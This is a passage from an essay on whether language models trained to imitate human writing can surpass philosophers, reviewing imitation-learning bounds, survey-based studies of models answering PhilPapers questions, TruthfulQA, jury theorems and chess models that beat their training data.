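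His examples also depend heavily on the order people write things in. If the two primes came before the product, the model would only have to multiply. One commenter suggested using this to get better chess from a model. If the training games list the winner before the moves, a user can start by stating that White wins and get strong play from White, perhaps stronger than any human's. Philosophy papers also tend to announce the result first. A paper called *Two-boxing is irrational* states its conclusion in the title, so predicting the rest takes skill at finding arguments for that conclusion, which is good training for an advocate. But the title only shows that the author thinks the argument works, whereas the rules of chess determine who won.

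### Ability that sampling doesn't show

When a reply article sets out an argument and continues, "This fails because", a network that can find the flaw will predict the rest better than one that can't. Every such article therefore rewards finding flaws a little, and the skill may carry over to arguments that nobody has answered. But where the writer missed a mistake, prediction rewards not pointing it out. For example, a reader who wrote to Gardner defending the rule Nozick had already abandoned hadn't thought of the man with two possible fathers. A model that could construct that case would still get a lower loss on the letter by leaving it out.

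*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under any method of scoring texts between 0 and 1, the model's average score is at least the writers' average minus a distance between the two distributions of texts. The paper presents this as a guarantee of quality. But the distance is symmetric, so the model's average also can't exceed the writers' average by more than that distance. This is true even if the scores come from a perfect philosopher who knows all the answers. If the model matches the writers' distribution exactly, its essays are on average exactly as good as theirs.

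That is the strongest support for premise 2, but it applies only when the user samples from the model's own probabilities, in contexts like the ones in training. It doesn't restrict what the network can do internally, or what it could produce after further training with a different objective, such as RL with a verifier.

Loss can also be a poor guide to skill. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* reports that when image generators were further trained to classify pictures, their classification error kept falling smoothly as the models grew, even where the generative loss had levelled off. Classifying pictures is far from philosophy, and it took labelled examples to bring the skill out, but the result suggests that small improvements in prediction can accompany useful improvements in other abilities.

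How far a model's ability goes beyond that of the people whose writing it learned from depends on how it makes its predictions. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say, or *by* predicting what a person would say. For example, a model can forecast the outcome of a news story directly, or it can predict how a person would reason about the story step by step and reach a forecast that way. If the step-by-step forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people have written down, which work for the model for the same reason they work for people. The commenter expected that a sufficiently powerful predictor would gain nothing from copying these steps, but thought AI would transform the world well before such a predictor existed.

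For philosophy, the worrying possibility is that a model copies the steps. Another commenter pointed out that predicting people's random errors is hopeless, but the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to run through the process that led to it. If two-boxers are making a systematic mistake, reasoning as they do may be the simplest way to predict their essays, and a network with limited capacity will tend to learn the simplest method. Yudkowsky's actress knows better than the person she is playing, but the training objective doesn't guarantee that a model will know better than the people it imitates.

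### How a copy falls below the original

The discussion so far puts sampled answers at the writers' level if training goes well, but they can also end up below it. Some mistakes are unavoidable even if the training text contains none. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a base model will probably get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because an isolated fact gives it no pattern to learn. An obscure philosopher's view on an obscure question is a similar kind of fact.

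Early mistakes can cause later ones. This is a well-known problem in imitation learning, where a system learns a task by copying recordings of an expert. A model that learns to drive from a good driver's recordings has mostly seen the middle of the lane. A small error takes it towards the edge, where it has few examples to go on, so the next error becomes more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a bound on the damage:

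$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's total cost over a task of $T$ steps, and $J(\hat\pi)$ is the copy's. The bound assumes that each step's cost lies between 0 and 1. The number $\varepsilon$ is the copy's average rate of departing from the expert's choice, measured only in situations that the expert gets into. Roughly, the copy has a chance of about $\varepsilon$ of departing at each of $T$ steps, and it may then incur the full cost at every remaining step, which adds up to at most $T$, so multiplying the three quantities gives $T^2\varepsilon$.

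The bound is a worst case, but in some problems mistakes do grow quadratically with the length of the sequence. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a system predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. With an error rate of 1% in training and a sequence of 100 items, his formula gives about 29 expected mistakes, compared with one if errors did not compound.

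For the growth to be proportional to $T$, the expert must also be able to get back on course within a few steps of a mistake, and the copy must have learned what to do in the situations its own mistakes create. Ross and colleagues teach the copy this by letting it act, asking the expert what she would have done in each situation it reached, and adding her answers to the training data. For philosophy, that would mean asking a philosopher how to continue an essay whose second paragraph contains the model's mistake. Published papers offer few examples of such continuations, because authors usually fix their mistakes before they publish.

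Language models may be less exposed to the problem than the bound suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that the error of a model copying an expert need not grow with the length of the task if the model is trained with the logarithmic loss that language models use. Their result assumes that the total payoff stays on a fixed scale and that the network can represent the expert exactly. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the error. The results for generating text were similar but less clear.

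Rohatgi and colleagues show that if the network can't represent the writers exactly, next-token prediction can again do worse as the text gets longer. They also show that in the worst case, no objective that adds up a loss for each token avoids this. They give a model of limited size learning the distribution of all text on the internet as a possible example.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that language models are fundamentally flawed because their errors compound. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post illustrated the argument with chess commentary. ChatGPT would at some point write that the queen had been captured when it hadn't, then build its analysis on that mistake, drifting further from anything a chess book would contain. Another commenter answered that people also make such mistakes and go back to fix them, and that a model can do the same. In a philosophical essay, the equivalent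 would be misstating an opponent's view early on and then spending ten pages refuting a position nobody holds. A model that can go back and correct itself might avoid this, but it isn't obvious that it would learn to do so by imitating finished papers.

Premise 2 is therefore mostly right about what a base model writes, but wrong if it also means that the model can have no skill its writers lacked. Minimising the loss moves sampled answers towards the writers' level, and compounding errors can make them worse than that. But the loss keeps rewarding better prediction well beyond what any person could achieve, so it doesn't limit the skills a model might learn to the human level. To establish an imitation ceiling for philosophy, one would still have to show that models don't learn such skills in practice, or that nothing can put them to use.

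## Evidence that models repeat philosophers' disagreements and errors

The mathematics of prediction shows which answers training favors, but not how closely real models' answers match those of philosophers. Researchers have mostly measured the match by giving models questionnaires that people had already filled in, so the comparison starts with philosophers' answers.

### What philosophers believe

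In autumn 2020, the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 colleagues to take a survey of up to 100 questions for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. Most held permanent posts in philosophy departments in six mainly English-speaking countries, and the rest worked elsewhere and published in English. A total of 1,785 people (23%) completed the survey. For each question they could accept a view, lean towards it, endorse several or write in their own. The table shows some answers from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, counting everyone who accepted or leaned towards a view.

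| Question | Most popular option | Second | Third | Number answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes, 39% | One box, 31% | | 1,071 |
| A teletransporter rebuilds you from new matter. Do you survive? | No, 40% | Yes, 35% | | 1,575 |
| Free will | Compatible with determinism, 59% | Exists and is incompatible with it, 19% | Doesn't exist, 11% | 1,758 |
| Eating animals | Meat is permissible, 48% | Only animal products such as milk are, 26% | Neither is, 18% | 1,764 |
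| Most fundamental normative concept | Value, 37% | Reasons, 25% | Ought, 14% | 861 |

On Newcomb's problem, 31% gave some other answer, so the real split is almost the same as the 40, 30 and 30 in the invented essays. A further 714 people skipped the question or said they didn't know the problem well enough. Decision theorists answered quite differently. Of the 48 who gave an answer, 73% chose two boxes and 21% chose one.

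That gap matters for any comparison with a language model, because a model learns from what people write, and the people who write about Newcomb's problem aren't a random sample of philosophers. A model that reproduced the literature perfectly could still end up far from the survey's percentages. The survey is still the best available record of how much philosophers disagree.

### Models impersonating physicists and philosophers

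Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, tested whether a model could reproduce the views of a whole population. They used an earlier survey of 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science about scientific realism, the view that successful science describes the world as it really is, including things nobody can see. Its main rival, instrumentalism, treats theories as tools for prediction. Each person had rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement).

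For each of the 535 people, the researchers wrote a prompt telling GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to be that person. A physicist's prompt gave their field, years of experience, and whether their work was theoretical or experimental, basic or applied. A philosopher's prompt gave the position the philosopher had declared in the debate. The model then rated the same 30 statements.

The researchers compared the average human and machine scores on each statement. The typical gap was 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. Among physicists, it ranged from 0.3 points for "Electrons exist" to 24.6 for the claim that general relativity is a predictive tool and reveals no underlying order of nature. The physicists' result is more impressive because their prompts contained no philosophical opinions. The model also came out before the survey, so it can't have memorised the results. More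 recent models did no better. For physicists, the gap was 8.6 points with GPT-4 and 8.5 with GPT-5-nano.

The model reproduced the average human scores much better than their spread. On average, the standard deviation of the human scores was larger than the model's by 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 for philosophers. People's scores on a statement tended to spread across the whole scale or pile up at one end, while the model's formed a single hump. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera think a human judge would probably fail to tell the human and simulated populations apart. That may be true if the judge saw only the averages, but a judge who saw all the answers could look for the missing extremes.

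They also found the machine personas more coherent than the people and suggest, provocatively by their own account, that machines may be better philosophers if coherence is the measure. Their coherence score is weak support for this. They reversed the scores on instrumentalist statements so that a high score always favours realism, then subtracted the standard deviation of each respondent's scores from 50, the largest possible standard deviation. Someone who answered 50 to everything would therefore get the top coherence score without holding any view. Since the model avoided extreme scores, some of its extra coherence is probably just caution.

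### Where the variety goes

Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, ran a similar test on the PhilPapers questions with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They collected the public profiles and survey answers of 277 philosophers. They gave each model a philosopher's specialisms, interests and education, and asked it to answer as that philosopher. They then scored the answers from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept) and measured how much the scores varied on each question.

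The human answers had an average variance of 0.062, compared with 0.043 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.026 for GPT-5.1. On ten questions, Claude gave the same answer for every philosopher it impersonated.

Some of this loss is a matter of arithmetic. If $Y$ is a philosopher's answer and $X$ is the profile, the variance of the answers splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]$$

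The left part comes from differences between the average answers for different profiles, and the right part comes from disagreement among people with the same profile. Shi and Haupt set the temperature to zero, so a model gave one answer per profile and the right part disappeared. Even a model that had learned the exact distribution of opinion would have looked too uniform.

Taking the most likely answer for each person can also exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose 60% of the specialists in some field accept a view and 40% of everyone else does. The best single guess is "accept" for every specialist and "reject" for everyone else, so a difference of 20 percentage points becomes 100. This may partly explain one of Shi and Haupt's findings. In the full survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason,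 but in the models' answers they were 69 points more likely on average.

In GPT-5.1's answers, specialising in philosophy of biology had a correlation of 0.93 with the view that a person is a biological organism. The full survey showed no significant link between the two, and its strongest correlation between any specialism and any view was 0.29. Only 19% of philosophers favour the biological view of personal identity, against 44% for a psychological one, so if philosophers of biology are like the rest, GPT-5.1 wasn't giving their most likely answer. It seems to have matched "biology" with "biological". The 277 profiles included fewer than five philosophers of biology, so the evidence that the link is spurious comes mainly from the full survey.

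Shi and Haupt also checked whether the models' answers to different questions correlate in the same way as philosophers' answers. For example, physicalists, who think everything is physical, tend to be atheists. The match was weak for every model, and the researchers conclude that models rely on associations between words instead of coherent philosophical reasoning. The human data are too sparse to support that conclusion. The philosophers had answered only 19% of the questions, and if the gaps fell at random, only about ten people would have answered any given pair. Correlations from ten people are mostly noise, so even a model that imitated philosophers perfectly would match them poorly.

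The models made their largest errors on whether one would choose immortality, which philosophers split on 45% to 41%. The typical error there was 0.485 on the scale from 0 to 1. Answering 0.5 for everyone in a group evenly divided between full acceptance and full rejection gives a typical error of 0.5, so the models did little better than someone who knew nothing about the individuals.

### Models answering for themselves

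A model asked to play a philosopher may be able to imitate views it wouldn't give as its own. David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University London, put the 2020 questions to a range of leading models. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* quotes his finding that the models "often agree with each other, even when the philosophers tend to disagree". He had expected larger differences between, say, Claude and Grok, whose developers market them very differently. The summary gives no figures, so it's unclear how strong the agreement is, which would matter to anyone hoping to get a range of opinions by asking several models.

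If models gave the majority view among philosophers, their agreement would be easy to explain. An informal test, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, asked five systems, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, how they would answer "if you had opinions". One system chose the most popular option on each of the last five of the survey's main questions. It said that time has no privileged present, that one should switch the trolley to save five people, that truth is correspondence to the facts, that vagueness comes from language, and that zombies, beings physically like us but without consciousness, are conceivable but impossible.

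But the models Freeborn tested differed from philosophers on other questions. Their answers favoured vegetarianism or veganism, while the most popular view among philosophers is that eating meat is permissible. Their answers also treated reasons as more fundamental than value, while philosophers more often treat value as more fundamental. Freeborn notes that the answers resemble the clusters of belief found among effective altruists and Bayesian rationalists, two overlapping communities that write a great deal online. He suggests training data and system prompts (the standing instructions that developers give a model) as possible causes. He also warns against calling the answers beliefs, since a model may be playing a role and may change its answer under pressure.

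*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models more broadly, with 42 multiple-choice questions covering 119 positions on matters such as human nature and society. The models agreed with one another on about half of the positions. Many of the shared answers avoid taking sides. For example, the models answered that human nature comes from both biology and environment, and is both rational and irrational. Nobody has established how people in general answer this questionnaire, so we can't tell from this result whether the models agree more than people do.

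### The Dennett model

In March 2022, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser used a language model to imitate Daniel Dennett, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will (*Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, 2023). They took GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful model, and trained it further on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. They asked Dennett ten questions, which he answered briefly, and then collected four answers to each from the model. They discarded answers that were too short, one that referred to Dennett in the third person and one that was potentially offensive, but never chose answers for quality.

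Readers had to pick Dennett's answer from a set of five, four of which the model had written, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett's work chose correctly 51% of the time, though the researchers had expected at least 80%. Blog readers, most of whom had advanced degrees in philosophy, were right 48% of the time. Ordinary participants, two thirds of whom had never taken a philosophy class, were right 24% of the time, which was not reliably better than chance.

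The experts found the question of whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs especially hard. Dennett replied that the best way is still the old-fashioned one, having a baby. Only five of the 25 experts picked his answer. Eleven picked one of the model's answers, which said that some existing robots already have beliefs and mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks. The experts were looking for what Dennett typically says, and the model's answer sounded more typical of him than his own. Dennett's early work can be read as generous in attributing beliefs to machines, and he later said he wished he had added a sentence to make his view clearer.

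The researchers also checked whether the model had copied from Dennett's writings. Most of the overlaps of six or more words were stock phrases such as "to fall into the trap of". The model reused his five-word phrases more often than he did, at about 38 different phrases per thousand words against his 24. The researchers suggest that it may be a "supernormal" Dennett, more prone to his favourite patterns of phrasing than he was.

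Schwitzgebel and colleagues treat readers' failure to tell the model's answers from Dennett's as a sign of quality. This is partly reasonable, because nonsense would have been easy to spot. But the test measures resemblance to Dennett, so an answer better than his would have stood out as much as a bad one. The answers were also no longer than 146 words, which is enough to state a position but hardly enough to defend it. Readers couldn't raise objections and see how the model responded. The researchers expected that the experts would have told the model from Dennett in a real conversation.

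Some of the model's answers matched Dennett's style but were poorly reasoned. Asked about animal suffering, it said that you can't treat a dog badly, and in the next sentence that you can treat him well or badly. No expert mistook this answer for Dennett's. GPT-3 is several generations old, and current models are far less likely to contradict themselves so plainly. But for any model, passing the test shows that it can predict what a philosopher would say, which is the ability pretraining rewards. It doesn't show whether the model could have reached the same answers through the philosopher's reasoning.

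### Imitative falsehoods

None of these studies can show that a model has copied a mistake, because there is no agreed list of mistakes in philosophy. Such a list does exist for facts. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. For example, people often say, wrongly, that cracking your knuckles a lot causes arthritis. Lin and her co-authors call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if a model gives it because such answers are common in its training text.

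The best model Lin and her co-authors tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The larger models were generally less truthful than the smaller ones. This would be expected if the errors come from imitation, since a larger model is better at predicting what people write, including their misconceptions. When the researchers edited the questions so that no popular misconception applied, the larger models did better than the smaller ones, so they were not just worse at answering questions. The researchers had kept some of the questions because GPT-3 tended to get them wrong, so the 58% understates how often models of that time were truthful in general.

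The result shows that a model trained to imitate text can become less truthful as it gets better at its training task. A philosophical version would need mistakes that are common in the literature but now agreed to be mistakes. The rule that Nozick gave up is a possible example. A researcher could check whether models still defend it when the question doesn't mention his counterexample.

### Moral judgments that depend on wording

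Researchers can also detect some errors in ethics without knowing the right answers. If two questions describe the same choice in different words and a person answers them inconsistently, at least one answer is wrong. People often make this mistake. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera cite evidence that philosophical judgments change with wording, question order and even how much the respondent has drunk. Shi and Haupt cite work showing that professional philosophers have cognitive biases too.

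*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, compared several models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of 285 Americans. The models had a stronger omission bias than the people, meaning that they usually preferred letting harm happen to acting in a way that causes it. In later experiments, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so a model might advise against an action when asked whether to do it and against refraining when asked whether to refrain. The people didn't show this pattern.

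The models' leaning towards "no" is the clearest error in the study, since it's an error on any moral theory, but people didn't share it. The preference for omission is harder to classify as an error. Many moral philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and in the 2020 survey 56% said one shouldn't push a man off a bridge to save five others, while 22% said one should. Someone who shares the majority's view could see the models' answers as roughly correct.

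### Errors from text and errors from post-training

Most published tests use finished chatbots, so an error in their answers could come from either pretraining or post-training. The most direct way to find out which is to ask a base model and its post-trained version the same questions. If the base model already makes the error, the cause is probably the text it learned from, but if only the post-trained version makes it, the cause must be something the developers or raters did.

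The few comparisons of this kind have had mixed results. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base version of GPT-4 was only slightly better on *TruthfulQA* than GPT-3.5, and that post-training improved its score a great deal. Popular misconceptions thus seem to come from the training text, and human raters can help remove them because they can look up the right answer. By contrast, Cheung and her co-authors compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that the biases they found probably came from fine-tuning the models to be chatbots.

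Shi and Haupt's experiment offers weaker evidence on the loss of variety. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to prefer philosophers' actual answers from the 2009 edition of the survey to the opposite answers. The links between its answers to different questions became more like those among philosophers, but the average variance per question fell from 0.042 to 0.028. The number of questions on which the model gave everyone the same answer rose from 7 to 15. Training on preferences can therefore reduce disagreement even when the preferences come from people who disagree. Shi and Haupt call the earlier version the base model, but they may only mean that they hadn't yet trained it themselves, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

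A cleaner test for philosophy would put the PhilPapers questions to the public base and post-trained versions of the same model. Researchers would have to place each question in something like an interview transcript to get an answer from the base model, and use the same wording for both versions. They would measure the probability the model assigns to each option, because a single answer at temperature zero hides any disagreement the model has learned. If the base model gave "one box" and "two boxes" similar probabilities on Newcomb's problem, and the post-trained version gave nearly all the probability to one, the apparent conviction would come from post-training.

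The same test could help explain why Freeborn's models favour vegetarianism. Philosophers who write about eating animals may well be more opposed to it than philosophers in general, and a base model that had learned mainly from them would lean the same way. If the base model instead matched the survey, the likelier cause would be raters' preferences or developers' instructions.

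## Combining the judgments of many thinkers

The surveys suggest that models reproduce a group's average opinion better than its variety. Some people who reject the imitation ceiling would count this as a strength, because the combined judgment of many people can be more accurate than that of any one of them. A model learns from millions of writers, so even if it only imitated them, it could judge more accurately than any of them.

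### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematics behind this reply goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, worked out how the size of a jury affects its verdicts. He assumed that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that every juror has the same probability $p$ of choosing it. He also assumed that the jurors are independent, so learning that one of them is wrong tells you nothing about the others. For an odd number $N$ of jurors, the probability that the majority is right is

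$$P = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k},$$

where each term is the probability that exactly $k$ jurors are right.

If each juror is right 55% of the time, a majority of three is right about 57% of the time, a majority of 101 about 84%, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9%. The share of correct votes settles near 55% as the jury grows, so it almost never falls below half. By the same reasoning, if each juror is right only 45% of the time, larger juries do worse, and a majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time.

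When there are more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it is enough that each juror is more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one. If each juror has a 40% chance of being right and a 30% chance of making each of two mistakes, a large enough jury will almost always give the correct answer the most votes.

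### How a language model can take a vote

Suppose 101 people write about each of many yes-or-no questions, and each is right 55% of the time, independently of the others. A model that learns how often they give each answer and samples at those rates will also be right 55% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, so lower temperatures favor the more common answer. A split of 55 to 45 becomes about 60 to 40 at a temperature of 0.5 and 88 to 12 at 0.1. Near zero, the model almost always gives the majority's answer, so it is right on about 84% of the questions.

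Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved when a model trained on many experts can beat the best of them. They assume that the model fits its training data perfectly and that every expert is equally likely to have produced each example. At a sampling temperature of 1, the model can't beat the best expert, because its probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities and its expected score is therefore the average of their scores. At a low enough temperature, it does beat the best expert if its most likely answers score better on average than that expert does.

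They give two cases in which this holds. One is a single expert who knows the right answers but sometimes picks at random, since the random picks disappear at low temperature. The other is a group of experts who each know one subject and guess at random elsewhere. With ten experts and four possible answers, the right answer gets 10% from the specialist plus a quarter of the other nine experts' 90%, or 32.5% in total, and each wrong answer gets 22.5%. If the questions are spread evenly over the subjects, each expert is right 32.5% of the time, while the model at low temperature is always right. But if the nine non-specialists all believed the same wrong answer, that answer would get 90% to the right answer's 10%, and the model would choose it.

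Low temperature is also a poor way to count votes when the answer is an essay, because the model picks the most likely word at each step, which may not lead to the most likely conclusion. Suppose 40% of essays on Newcomb's problem open with a definition of causal decision theory and favour two boxes. The other 60% favour one box, but half of them open with a joke and half with a story about the predictor. A model that always takes the most likely continuation will start with the definition and end up favouring two boxes, the minority view. Sampling many whole essays and counting their conclusions avoids this. As the number of samples grows, the top conclusion converges to the model's most common one. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that accuracy therefore converges to the share of questions on which that conclusion is correct.

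### A chess model that beat its teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess. They took about a billion games from Lichess, a free chess website, and trained three models on games by players with ratings of at most 1000, 1300 and 1500. The training data contained only the written moves and the result of each game, not the rules, pictures of the board or the players' ratings. To rate the models, they had each one play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and counted a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

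The models trained on chess players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, better than anyone in their training data. They surpassed those players only at low temperatures. The researchers then used the chess engine Stockfish to judge the moves of the model trained on the weakest players.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning, as Stockfish estimates it | Moves that matched Stockfish's first choice |
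|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

The average gain is small because low temperature makes little difference in most positions, but in a few it raises the chance of winning by more than five percentage points. This is what you would expect if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally make blunders that differ from player to player, so that a vote removes them.

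The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data lacked variety, and moves in common positions did vary less in it than in the other two datasets. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays roughly like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't play like one rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. If that is right, voting recovers the skill that players share but can't supply what they all lack. The researchers say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

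Even so, two of the chess models learned only by imitation and became better at the task than everyone they imitated, so imitation doesn't always limit a model to the level of the people it learns from. Whether the same could happen in philosophy depends on whether philosophers' mistakes are like those of weak chess players.

### Experts who write about what they know

Voting fails when most people share a mistake, but a model may still learn the right answer if the people who know it write more about the subject. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, give a condition for this with two experts, $a$ and $b$:

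$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a|x) - g(b|x))\big] > 0$$

Here $r_a(x)$ is how well $a$ does on question $x$ on average, and $g(a|x)$ is the share of the text about $x$ that $a$ wrote. The condition is that, on the whole, whoever is better on a question also writes more about it. For example, a lawyer and a cryptographer might each be right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's. If they write equally about both fields, a model that samples from their text is right 70% of the time, which is also each person's average across the two fields. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, the model is right 82% of the time, even without lowering the temperature.

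Abreu and colleagues also trained models on paragraphs about invented people and places, written by simulated experts who held both true and false beliefs. When each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest, a model trained on the writing of 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. Voting worked because the wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities, which left the correct answer as the most common one.

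In another experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but mostly wrote about those. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it fell as the experts wrote more about subjects they didn't know. Abreu and colleagues present this kind of specialization as the remedy when non-experts share misconceptions. But the false beliefs in this experiment seem to have been random too, so it doesn't directly test whether the remedy works against a popular error. Questions that needed facts from two different experts were harder. The model got 34% of these right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got over 60% right.

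### Philosophers as a jury

A vote can find the correct answer to a philosophical question only if there is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that having a correct answer doesn't require moral realism. A moral fact that a society has constructed would be enough, as long as it exists before the vote and doesn't depend on it. Carlsmith's standard, what people would endorse on reflection, might also qualify because it can differ from what they say now. Ambiguity is a more practical problem. If one-boxers and two-boxers mean different things by "rational", a vote between them combines answers to two different questions.

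Each philosopher must also be more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. Nobody can measure this for open questions without knowing the answers. A good record on other questions isn't enough, since someone who is right about most things can still usually be wrong about a confusing kind of question. Open philosophical questions may well be confusing in this way, because people tend to stop arguing about the ones they find easy to settle.

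Independence is the least plausible condition. If each philosopher had an independent 55% chance of choosing correctly between one box and two in Newcomb's problem, each extra vote for one side would multiply the odds that it is correct by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, two-boxers outnumbered one-boxers by roughly 85. A margin that large would turn even odds into odds of millions to one that two-boxing is correct, which hardly any two-boxer would claim.

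Philosophers who have never met can make the same mistake for the same reason. The encyclopedia lists shared evidence, language, concepts and methods among the common causes of votes, and a secret ballot does not remove them. Philosophers who studied with the same teachers have also learned which cases to take seriously and which objections to dismiss. Fashion has a similar effect. When logical positivism was popular, many of its supporters had presumably learned it from other supporters, so the hundredth supporter's agreement added little evidence beyond that of the first ten.

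If $\rho$ is the average correlation between one judge being right and another being right, the variance of the share of correct votes is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\big(1 + (N-1)\rho\big),$$

a standard result that *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses to explain why adding voters stops helping. With independent judges, the variance shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. With a positive correlation, it never falls below $p(1-p)\rho$. Dividing $N$ by the expression in large brackets gives the equivalent number of independent judges. At a correlation of 0.1, which is fairly weak, 101 philosophers are worth about nine independent ones, and a million are worth ten. A majority of nine independent judges who are each right 55% of the time is right about 62% of the time, not 84%. This is only a rough guide, because the same average correlation can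 come from different patterns of shared error.

For example, suppose the available arguments point the right way on 60% of questions, and each philosopher is right 70% of the time on those. On the other 40%, the arguments mislead, and each philosopher is right only 30% of the time. A single philosopher is then right on 54% of all questions. The majority view of a large group is right on about 60%, because it is almost always right where the arguments are good and almost always wrong where they mislead. On the misleading questions, voting cuts the chance of a right answer from 30% to almost zero, so adding more philosophers can't raise the overall figure above 60%.

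### Which votes to count

Counting only specialists may be better, because adding weaker judges to a small, strong group can make its verdicts worse. Five independent specialists who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority about 84% of the time, the same as 101 independent people who are each right 55% of the time.

Identifying the strong judges is difficult. In the 2020 survey, 73% of decision theorists chose two boxes, compared with 39% of all who answered. Decision theorists may be right more often because they know the arguments better. But people who find causal reasoning convincing may also be more likely to go into decision theory, or may learn to find it convincing there. The survey results are consistent with all of these explanations. In medicine, one could compare specialists' diagnoses with what happened to the patients, but nobody has an equivalent record for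 Newcomb's problem.

A language model's training text already determines how much weight each thinker's views get. Specialists write most of the technical papers on their subject, so their views get extra weight, which helps if Abreu and colleagues' condition holds. But prolific authors and online communities also get extra weight because they write so much. This may partly explain why the answers in Freeborn's tests resembled the views of effective altruists and rationalists.

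Majority views on separate questions can also contradict one another. For example, a third of writers might think that causing serious suffering for a minor pleasure is wrong, that eating factory-farmed meat does this, and therefore that eating it is wrong. Another third might accept only the principle, and the last third only the claim about meat, so both groups reject the conclusion. Two thirds of the writers would then accept each premise, but two thirds would reject the conclusion. A model that gave the most common answer to each question would give an inconsistent set of answers that none of the writers accept.

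A group can instead vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, or vote only on the conclusion. According to the encyclopedia, which works better depends roughly on whether the voters are better judges of the premises or of the conclusion. Philosophers also disagree about which of these people judge better, since some trust general principles over verdicts on particular cases and others do the reverse.

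### Asking several models

In practice, someone who wants many opinions from AI will ask several models the same question. Bentham's Bulldog suggests looking for convergence among differently trained AIs. He reasons that they should converge if they are getting at the truth, so people could trust them where they do. The inference from convergence to truth is weaker, because models can also converge on an error they all learned from the same text.

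Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions with known answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average on one leaderboard of 71 models, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of the agreement probably comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong option will attract people as well as models, but that gives no reason to expect a vote to remove the error.

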